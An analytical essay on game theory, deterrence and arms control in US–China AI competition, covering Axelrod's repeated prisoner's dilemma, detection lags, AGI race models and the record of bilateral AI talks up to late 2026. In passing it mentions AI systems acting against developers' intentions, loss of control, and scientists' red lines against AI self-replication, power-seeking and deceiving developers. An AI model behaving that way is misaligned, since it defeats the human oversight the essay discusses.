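# The shadow of the future in US–China AI competition and proposals for AI arms control

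## When does the prospect of future dealings make restraint pay?

The shadow of the future is how much expected future dealings affect a choice made now. Rivals who will meet only once have little reason to pass up an advantage, but those who expect to face each other for decades may hold back, because a side that cheats today can lose more than it gained once the other stops cooperating. Political scientists developed the idea during the Cold War, often with American and Soviet weapons in mind.

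The United States and China now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. Both develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and both want AI for their armed forces. This has led to proposals for arms control, which is any agreed limit between rivals on having, testing, deploying or using a military capability. No world government exists to enforce such a limit, so it would last only while each side judged that keeping it served its interests better than breaking it. Game theory offers a way to work out when that would be so.

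### A single round

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For two states building AI, cooperation means restraint and defection means racing. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) uses the payoffs below, with A's points first in each pair.

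| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are T = 5, the temptation to race while the other side holds back; R = 3, the reward for mutual restraint; P = 1, the punishment for mutual racing; and S = 0, the "sucker's payoff" for holding back alone. Racing gives A 5 points instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races, so A does better by racing whatever B does. B can reason the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promises do not help, because neither side can bind itself to keep them.

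The figures are illustrative. Each side only has to rank the outcomes in the order T, R, P, S and prefer steady mutual restraint (here 3 points a round) to taking turns exploiting the other (an average of 2.5). The two sides need not value the outcomes equally, or even in comparable units.

Military planners have reasoned in much this way without using game theory. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway toward the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared building alone, letting Russia build alone, and both building, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

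### Repeating the game

Suppose instead that the same two states choose repeatedly, with no fixed end. The next round counts for less than the present one, because people prefer benefits sooner and because the dealings might stop. The continuation weight, w, reflects both reasons and is the value today of one point in the next round. At w = 0.9, one point in every round is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − w), or 10 points.

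Now let each side follow a harsh rule: hold back until the other races, then race forever. Against such a rival, steady restraint is worth R/(1 − w). A state that cheats collects T once and P in every round afterwards, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Restraint pays at least as well when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which simplifies to **w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**.

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss the cheater suffers in each later round. At w = 0.9, restraint is worth 30 points and cheating 14. At w = 0.3, restraint is worth 4.3 and cheating 5.4.

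The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 4, a weight of 0.33 is enough. If mutual racing becomes less painful, so that P rises from 1 to 2, the threshold rises to 0.67. Each state has its own payoffs and patience, so an agreement requires each to meet its own threshold.

Axelrod's best-known results concern a milder strategy than permanent punishment. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another. The simplest of the fourteen entries, tit for tat, won. It holds back in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. After publishing the results, Axelrod ran a second tournament with sixty-two entries, and tit for tat won again.

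Because tit for tat punishes cheating less severely than permanent retaliation does, it needs a higher w to deter it. A rival can race in one round, accept the retaliation while holding back in the next, and then race again, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. To make this unprofitable as well, w must reach the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), which is 0.67 with these payoffs. At w = 0.6, steady restraint against tit for tat earns 7.5 points and alternating earns 7.8, although permanent punishment would deter cheating at that weight.

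When w is above the threshold, restraint can be sustained, but it is not guaranteed. If a rival always races, the best reply is to race too, whatever the value of w. Two states can therefore stay stuck racing each other however long they expect their dealings to last.

### When cheating goes unnoticed

In the calculation so far, a cheat enjoys a single round of advantage before the other side responds. A secret weapons program may run for much longer. Call the detection lag k, the number of rounds that pass before the other side notices the cheating and answers it. The cheat now collects T for k rounds and P from then on, and permanent punishment deters only if

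**w^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**.

The right-hand side is still 0.5. But the left-hand side shrinks with every extra round of delay, so w itself has to be higher.

| Detection lag (rounds) | Lowest w that supports restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Suppose two fairly patient governments value a payoff in the next round at 95 percent of the same payoff now, and their dealings have a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The continuation weight, w, is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. At a lag of two rounds, w^k is 0.58, above the required 0.5, so steady restraint is worth 12.5 points and cheating 11.2. At a lag of three, w^k drops to 0.44 and cheating is worth 13.5. One extra round of concealment makes the agreement unenforceable, even though the governments' patience and the payoffs are unchanged. If the chance of their dealings ending fell from 20 to 16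 percent per round, restraint would still be worth slightly more than cheating at a three-round lag.

This is why verification, the means by which one side checks that the other keeps an agreement, matters so much to arms control. Axelrod argues that an agreement can be stable only if violations come to light soon enough. He and Jervis also recommend splitting a large bargain into many small steps, so that neither side risks much on any one of them, but this advice depends on each side being able to see each step. If a violation takes a year to discover, dividing the year into more rounds raises the weight of each next round but adds proportionally more rounds before discovery, so w^k doesn't change. The political scientist James Fearon derived the same condition in continuous time in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). In his version, the condition depends on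 the discount rate multiplied by the calendar time that a violation goes unanswered.

### Last rounds and misread signals

The argument also depends on the future having no known end. If both sides know that round ten is the last, both will race in it, because there is no later round in which to reward restraint or punish racing. Since both will race in round ten whatever happens in round nine, neither has a reason to hold back in round nine either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so both sides race from the start.

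Cooperation can unravel when both sides know which round of the game is the last, but how much this matters is debatable. Fearon attaches little importance to the result because small changes to the game, such as some uncertainty about when it ends, can undo it. Great powers rarely know when their dealings will end.

The problem is more serious when one side can end the interaction. Axelrod's analysis assumes that neither player can eliminate the other. A decisive advantage, a lead so large that the other side can no longer retaliate, violates that assumption and removes the threat of later punishment. Fearon raises this problem for civil wars, in which the faction that captures the state can permanently cripple its opponents with a single defection. It matters equally for models of a US–China race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to replace human thinking in most economic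 and military tasks.

Even trying to eliminate a rival can shorten the shadow of the future. Axelrod warns against trying to drive another major power into bankruptcy, citing Japan in 1941. American economic sanctions convinced Japan's leaders that their position would only get worse, so they attacked Pearl Harbor while they still could, although they knew the United States was much stronger.

A state may also mistake a harmless test for a violation, or miss a real one. Under permanent punishment, if each side misreads one move in a hundred, there is about a 63 percent chance that a mistake will end cooperation for good within fifty rounds. Tit for tat does better, though a single misreading can set off what Axelrod calls an echo, in which the two sides take turns retaliating for each other's last retaliation. When he reran his first tournament with a 1 percent chance of misperception, defections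 rose considerably, but tit for tat still came first, partly because a second error would often end the echo that the first had started.

Axelrod's remedy is to respond quickly but with slightly less than the original provocation, perhaps "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat." He cites a proposal that NATO move one American division to Europe for every three that the Soviet Union mobilized. The response would be automatic, so that Moscow could recognize it as a response, and small enough for the exchange to die down. The detection lag complicates this somewhat, because a state that waits to be sure before it retaliates makes fewer mistakes but gives a real cheat more time.

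### How the idea entered international relations

Jervis had applied much of this reasoning to international politics before Axelrod's book appeared. He studied the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. He analyzed it using the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, also called the trust dilemma. In the stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to defect if it does not.

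Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely in either game when mutual restraint brings larger gains, exploiting the other side brings smaller gains, mutual racing does more harm, and being exploited does less. It also depends on what each side expects the other to do. He put particular weight on the harm from being exploited. A state that can survive a betrayal can wait and see, but one that a single betrayal could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. The central disagreement in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb was whether the United States could survive a Soviet lead. Opponents of a crash program thought it had enough of a margin to do so, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. Where both sides would cooperate if they trusted each other, inspection can help by easing immediate fears and giving warning of later dangers. But Jervis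 concedes that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee what a future government will want.

In his *Citation Classic Commentary* (1992), Axelrod also traced his interest in game theory to international politics, especially the risk of nuclear war. His most striking example was trench warfare in the First World War. Where the same small units faced each other for long periods, soldiers often disobeyed orders and avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. Axelrod concluded that cooperation depends more on a durable relationship than on trust or friendship. He was hopeful about the major powers because they can be fairly sure of dealing with one another year after year.

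Axelrod and Robert Keohane extended the argument in "Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy" (1985), where anarchy means the absence of any government above states. They wrote that the effect of the shadow of the future depends on long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about others' actions and quick feedback when those actions change. Scholars in this tradition also argued that international institutions could help by making dealings more regular and monitoring easier.

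### Fearon's objection: a long future also rewards holding out

Fearon accepts that a long shadow of the future makes agreements easier to enforce, but he objects that states must first settle which agreement to enforce. Both sides would nearly always prefer any of several treaties to none, but they disagree about which is best. The longer a treaty will last, the more its exact terms matter, and the more reason each side has to wait for the other to give way.

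Fearon models international agreements as a game in two phases. In the first, two states each hold out for their preferred version of a deal, though both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime, until one concedes. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the agreed terms. If neither version would be enforceable, the states have no reason to bargain seriously. If both would be, each state has a reason to hold out for the version it prefers. More patient states are less tempted to cheat on a treaty, but in the equilibria that involve delay they also take longer to agree on one, since the expected wait is inversely proportional to the discount rate. In one of Fearon's examples, leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year and the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year about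 63 percent of the time, with an average wait of one year. Halving the discount rate doubles the average wait.

The result depends on strong assumptions, chiefly that only two deals are available. If the states can choose any compromise between the two and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. If each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, long delays become possible again, because holding out is a way to show strength. Fearon therefore claims only that costly standoffs will occur in some cases where earlier theorists expected cooperation. Bargaining is also not always the main obstacle. Drezner (2000) found that multilateral economic sanctions break down because firms and governments defect from them, not because the countries fail to agree on terms.

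For arms control, Fearon's main evidence is the early Cold War. Monitoring was difficult in the 1950s because the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, and the talks were mostly not serious. Progress came where each side could observe the other. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered atmospheric tests, which either side could easily detect, and reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles. But by then the hardest questions in the missile talks were which weapons to count and what relative levels to set. Fearon also doubts that better monitoring would have produced a deal in the 1950s. In a memorandum of June 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. Dulles expected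 the rivalry to last and thought the Soviets would have to back down first.

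## Is the US–China AI rivalry an arms race, and does it have a finish line?

The threat of later retaliation can restrain two rivals only if their rivalry will continue. Much American writing on AI, however, describes the contest with China as a race that ends when one country wins. The prospects for arms control depend a good deal on whether that description is accurate.

### Scharre's case against the label

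Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, rejects the term "arms race." In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he tests it against Michael Wallace's definition, which covers only states of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because each is responding to the other. Military budgets normally grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25.

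Scharre accepts that the United States and China are arguably comparable and closely engaged rivals, but their competition does not meet the spending part of the definition of an arms race. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defense budget for fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 percent of the total. Scharre adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that its largest benefits may come from civilian use. Early industrializers gained power over rivals in this way during the nineteenth century, but it took decades and there was no single moment of victory.

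Scharre still thinks the competition is dangerous. If one side automates its forces to react faster, the other has to follow, and wars may then move too quickly for leaders on either side to control. High-frequency trading has already caused "flash crashes" in financial markets, but regulators can halt trading, and nobody can halt a war in the same way.

He also worries that militaries will field AI systems before testing them properly, as they have with other technology. Under schedule pressure, the V-22 Osprey aircraft program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people.

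### What the newest budgets show

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget. He called the rivalry an "adoption competition," in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use the technology best.

Six months later the Pentagon asked for far more. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) puts the fiscal 2027 request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and the software that coordinates them, at $54.6 billion, up from the $225.9 million it received the year before. That is about 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion the administration requested for defense. The comparison is rough because some of the money is for hardware and other programs also pay for AI.

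However, only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the regular budget. Most of the rest depended on a separate reconciliation bill, and *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators doubted its prospects. Without that money, the item shrinks to less than 0.1 percent of the regular request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into regular funding, but that sum also covers other programs, including missile defense.

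Wallace's threshold applies to total military spending, and the American request would easily exceed it. MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* puts the increase at 44 percent in one year. But this is only a request, and the definition requires abnormal growth on both sides, caused by their rivalry. China's official military budget for 2025 was 1.78 trillion yuan, or about $245 billion, according to The Star's *The AI race* (2026), but we cannot tell from that total how much goes to AI. Scharre's argument from spending is weaker than it was in 2021, though American requests alone cannot refute it.

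### Does the race narrative do harm?

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, objects to the word for other reasons. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao points out that researchers, supply chains and open-source software still cross borders, so one country's progress is not simply the other's loss. Talk of a race also favors speed over safety and encourages each government to see the other's precautions as hostile. Where trust is low, officials may mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

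The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma show why the narrative could matter. If each government cares only about how far ahead it is, mutual restraint (3, 3) and mutual racing (1, 1) look equally good, because the gap is zero in both. A government that comes to think this way has nothing to gain from an agreement on mutual restraint, however long the relationship lasts.

In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao traces the change mainly to Washington, where the phrase "winning the AI race" began to appear in official documents. Xiao also writes that Western governments tend to expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more often want trust in place before they cooperate. If so, Chinese officials may want to postpone the inspections that Western governments would see as the way to begin.

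There is still a reasonable case that a race exists. *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (Brands 2025) argues that the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set that era's rules, and notes that both governments have published plans for winning. China displayed AI-powered uncrewed equipment at its 2025 military parade. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy that, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, treats moving too slowly as now riskier than moving imperfectly. This is close to the attitude Scharre warned about. If both governments behave as though they are racing, they create most of the dangers of a race, whatever their budgets show.

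### Could one side end the game?

None of this rules out cooperation through repeated dealings, since an arms race can go on for decades. The more serious difficulty is that the first country to reach AGI might gain a decisive advantage. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this case about superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He expects those who have it to "wield complete dominance over those who don't."

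If he is right, the winner collects the temptation payoff indefinitely, and no continuation weight is high enough to deter a state from cheating if it expects to succeed.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for the race to have a finish line. AI must increase military capability very fast, because rivals could otherwise keep up with projects of their own. It must also defeat existing deterrents, above all the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If AI spreads gradually through economies and armies, as Scharre expects, there may be no finish line.

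A rival might also punish a bid for decisive advantage before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states expect their rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. But this gives each side a reason to attack based on uncertain intelligence about the other's progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

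### A formal model of the race to AGI

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a game with a finish line. Two identical countries each choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which moves resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff, A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B, from adopting the technology later.

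If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which stands for dangers such as war, misuse or loss of control.

Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B) and lowers it by c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game is a stag hunt, a coordination game in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

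The illustrative figures below use A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, so the gain from accelerating alone is 1.6.

| A country's expected payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| It stays at baseline alone | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5.0 | 3.0 |

At c = 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they stayed at baseline. At c = 3, a country prefers caution if it expects its rival to be cautious, but it still accelerates if it expects its rival to, because it will suffer the shared loss anyway and accelerating improves its chance of coming first.

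The repeated version of the game keeps these payoffs but adds rounds. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p, and play continues. The countries then receive interim returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both stay at baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and, as Abraham and colleagues put it, "the game ends."

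If each country answers acceleration with permanent punishment, cooperation holds when

**c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)**.

The left side is what a cheater gives up, namely safety from the shared danger and the better interim returns from mutual caution. The right side is the immediate benefit of cheating, which is a better chance at the prize if AGI arrives this round and a higher interim return if it does not.

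With c = 1 again and interim returns of C = 0.3, D = 0.1 and F = 0.5, the countries can keep cooperating as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 60 percent. If A doubles to 20, that limit falls to about 32 percent. With a bigger prize, the countries can cooperate only while AGI still seems fairly distant.

The probability p plays a similar role to the continuation weight w, but in the ordinary repeated game, the end of the relationship only cuts off later payoffs. Here the final round also awards the prize, so a country that cheats at the right moment gains most when its rival can no longer respond. Slow detection makes this worse. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year and cheating goes unanswered for two years, there is a 36 percent chance that the game ends before any retaliation.

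Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model simplifies by giving both countries the same payoffs, having them agree on the risks, and keeping the chance of AGI arriving the same in every round. Because that chance does not depend on what the countries choose, accelerating affects which country reaches AGI first but not when AGI arrives. If racing also brings AGI closer, accelerating shortens the time the two sides have to reward or punish each other.

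### When repetition makes things worse

A second RAND model suggests that a longer game can even discourage cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might make possible, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, and finds that each addition strengthens the incentives to compete.

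This seems to contradict Axelrod, but his result depends on every round offering the same payoffs. In a technology race, a lead can carry over from one year to the next. Sabotage that sets a rival back may then benefit the saboteur in every later round, which makes it more valuable when more rounds lie ahead. Repetition supports restraint when cheating brings a temporary gain and a lasting penalty, but can undermine it when the gain also lasts.

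Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse, proliferation or AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. A government might tolerate a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in a single round of racing, but if every round carries that risk, the chance over twenty rounds is about 33 percent. A longer future therefore increases the expected harm from racing as well as the value of a lead. Whether this is enough to produce cooperation depends on how large governments believe the risk is and whether they consider future rounds at all.

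### Does shared danger lead to restraint?

Katzke and Futerman think the danger is already reason enough not to race. They start from the assumptions of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and put survival first. On those assumptions, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The developer could also lose control of a system able to defeat great powers. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge enormous power at home, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive that.

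Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two figures if read in the usual order, with the row player first, but the argument works only with the figures as given here.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that the other will do the same. They therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

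In another, much less reassuring example from the same paper, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. Restraint would be safer only if the United States were more than 90 percent sure that China was also holding back.

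The two examples differ in how much damage a state suffers when it holds back alone. In the first, holding back alone is only slightly worse than a mutual race. In the second, it is as bad as any other possible outcome, which seems closer to what believers in a decisive advantage fear. As Jervis argued about the security dilemma, a state that one betrayal could destroy can tolerate little doubt about whether its rival will cooperate.

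Katzke and Futerman also give too little support for their claim that the danger creates a trust dilemma. They write as though any non-negligible chance of disaster would make both countries prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. In the RAND model, countries have that preference only if the danger outweighs the expected gain from getting ahead. At c = 1, both countries know that racing harms them, but they race anyway. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that, above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Governments are not firms, but the finding shows that competitors can understand a shared danger and still race.

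### A close contest or a clear lead?

So far the two countries have been evenly matched. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the size of the lead should decide whether a country races. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, which matched some leading American models, and many Americans concluded that their country should race harder.

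Goldstein and Salib compare US–China AI competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish may sensibly race an opponent who is at the starting line, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. They also consider the objection that AI has no fixed finish line and that a bigger lead may bring ever bigger rewards. They reply that, in that case, extra effort is worth least when the two sides are tied, because neither has yet reached the point where a lead starts to compound.

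With the payoffs used above (A = 10, B = 2, c = 1), a race between equals is worth 5 to each side, so both would accept a truce that shared the benefits of AGI and gave each 6. If the United States instead has a 90 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 8.2 to it and 1.8 to China. China would still accept the truce, but the United States would refuse unless it put the shared danger (c) above 3.2.

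Parity makes an agreement more attractive to both sides, but it also makes the agreement more tempting to break, which increases the need for monitoring. When the two countries are close, a small secret advance can decide the outcome, whereas a country far ahead gains little from speeding up. Goldstein and Salib recognize that each country would suspect the other of racing in secret. They suggest a joint US–Chinese laboratory that stays at the frontier, with transparency focused on the most capable models.

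In early 2025 Goldstein and Salib judged the best publicly known Chinese model to be a generation behind the best American one. The Cipher Brief's 2026 article discusses a three-month gap between frontier models and warns that it could disappear quickly if the trailing side is better at putting AI to military use. A three-month lead would matter little if the benefits of AGI take years to spread through an economy and an army, but it could be decisive if the first AGI produces an overwhelming advantage within weeks.

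The two governments may also be measuring the race differently, and a near-tie favors a truce only if both see it as a tie. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States concentrates more on building frontier models, and China on spreading their use. Each could therefore believe that it leads where it matters, or soon will, which would give it a reason to hold out for better terms. Dulles had a similar reason in 1955, when he expected the Soviet economy to fall behind.

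## What have US–China talks on AI produced?

American and Chinese officials have rarely met to discuss AI. Their governments have agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI risks, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials also describe a broader understanding on military AI, reached in Shenzhen in November 2026. Nothing agreed so far limits what either country may build.

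### Experts met first

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy opened a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Track II talks bring together unofficial experts and former officials of rival states, unlike Track I talks, which are between governments. John Allen, a retired Marine general who then led Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, described the early meetings in paired essays for the magazine *Noema* in December 2020. Participants discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack, including nuclear command systems. They later published a glossary of AI terms so that the two sides would be less likely to use the same word for different things.

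Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons affirmed a principle that the United States had already adopted in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. This unofficial dialogue could therefore at most help explain why China came to accept the principle. The talks preceded the statement, and Fu knew the Chinese foreign ministry well, but the public record does not settle whether the talks influenced China's decision.

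The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and the West, began in Britain in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed "red lines" for AI systems. Under the proposal, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers. Participants at a meeting in Venice that September called for research on verification. Both governments now speak of keeping AI under human control, as the scientists do, but the phrase is so common in AI policy that this is weak evidence that the dialogues influenced them.

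Unofficial talks have been steadier than official ones. A Track II dialogue on the digital economy met in October 2024 and again a year later, when the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published recommendations to both governments. The governments were not holding AI talks at the time.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. They announced no date for the talks. They also made no pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and autonomous weapons, though press reports had predicted one. The leaders did restore military contacts that China had cut in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

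Those talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes them as the first AI dialogue between the two governments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. Afterward the White House said it had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint text and set no date for another session. They later agreed in principle to hold one, but Biden left office before it happened.

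In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Those talks had resumed only in November 2023, when officials met for the first time in almost five years.

Even so, when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, that November, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

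The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than some accounts suggest. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), for example, describes it as an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Under the statement, AI could still analyze radar data or recommend a response to the person who decides. The American review of 2022 had also promised human involvement in actions that inform the decision, as did a document from a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. China declined to endorse that document two months before Lima.

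The statement also required little of either country, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine order a nuclear launch. It did not define human control or provide for inspections or further talks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, valued it mainly as a precedent, calling it "a breaking of the seal" on doing something about AI together.

### The talks resume

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found little interest. The two countries' presidents did not announce anything on AI again for a year and a half. By the time President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House had become more worried about what uncontrolled AI could do, and US officials had already held quiet discussions with the Chinese.

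The two governments described the result differently. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on keeping AI models away from non-state actors. Five days after the leaders met, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the two countries had agreed to hold a government dialogue. The governments announced no date for it. Bessent's goal is a promising place to start, because neither country would have to give up a lead over the other to keep models away from terrorists or criminals.

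The next meeting took place during trade negotiations. On September 24, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, during the eighth round of economic talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington produced the most specific commitments so far. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

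The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence," or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice (Xinhua, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). A more important disagreement, over what the leaders had agreed, followed in November.

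The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting forces. On November 10, Bessent said it would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

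A communication channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defense minister, but China declined.

By early December, there was no public report that the November session had taken place. On October 8, a reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *When will the China–US AI dialogue hold its first meeting?* (in Chinese).

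### What did the leaders agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

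China's account is more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout mentions neither military AI nor an agreement about it, so for now the only evidence of the understanding is Bessent's statement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

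Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, and the Chinese wording is compatible with it. But Bessent described it in two different ways. A rule that humans must take part in *any* military decision made by AI would prevent a ship's defenses from firing automatically at incoming missiles, while a rule limited to *major* actions would probably allow that. "Involved" is also vague, since it could mean approving each strike or switching on a system hours beforehand.

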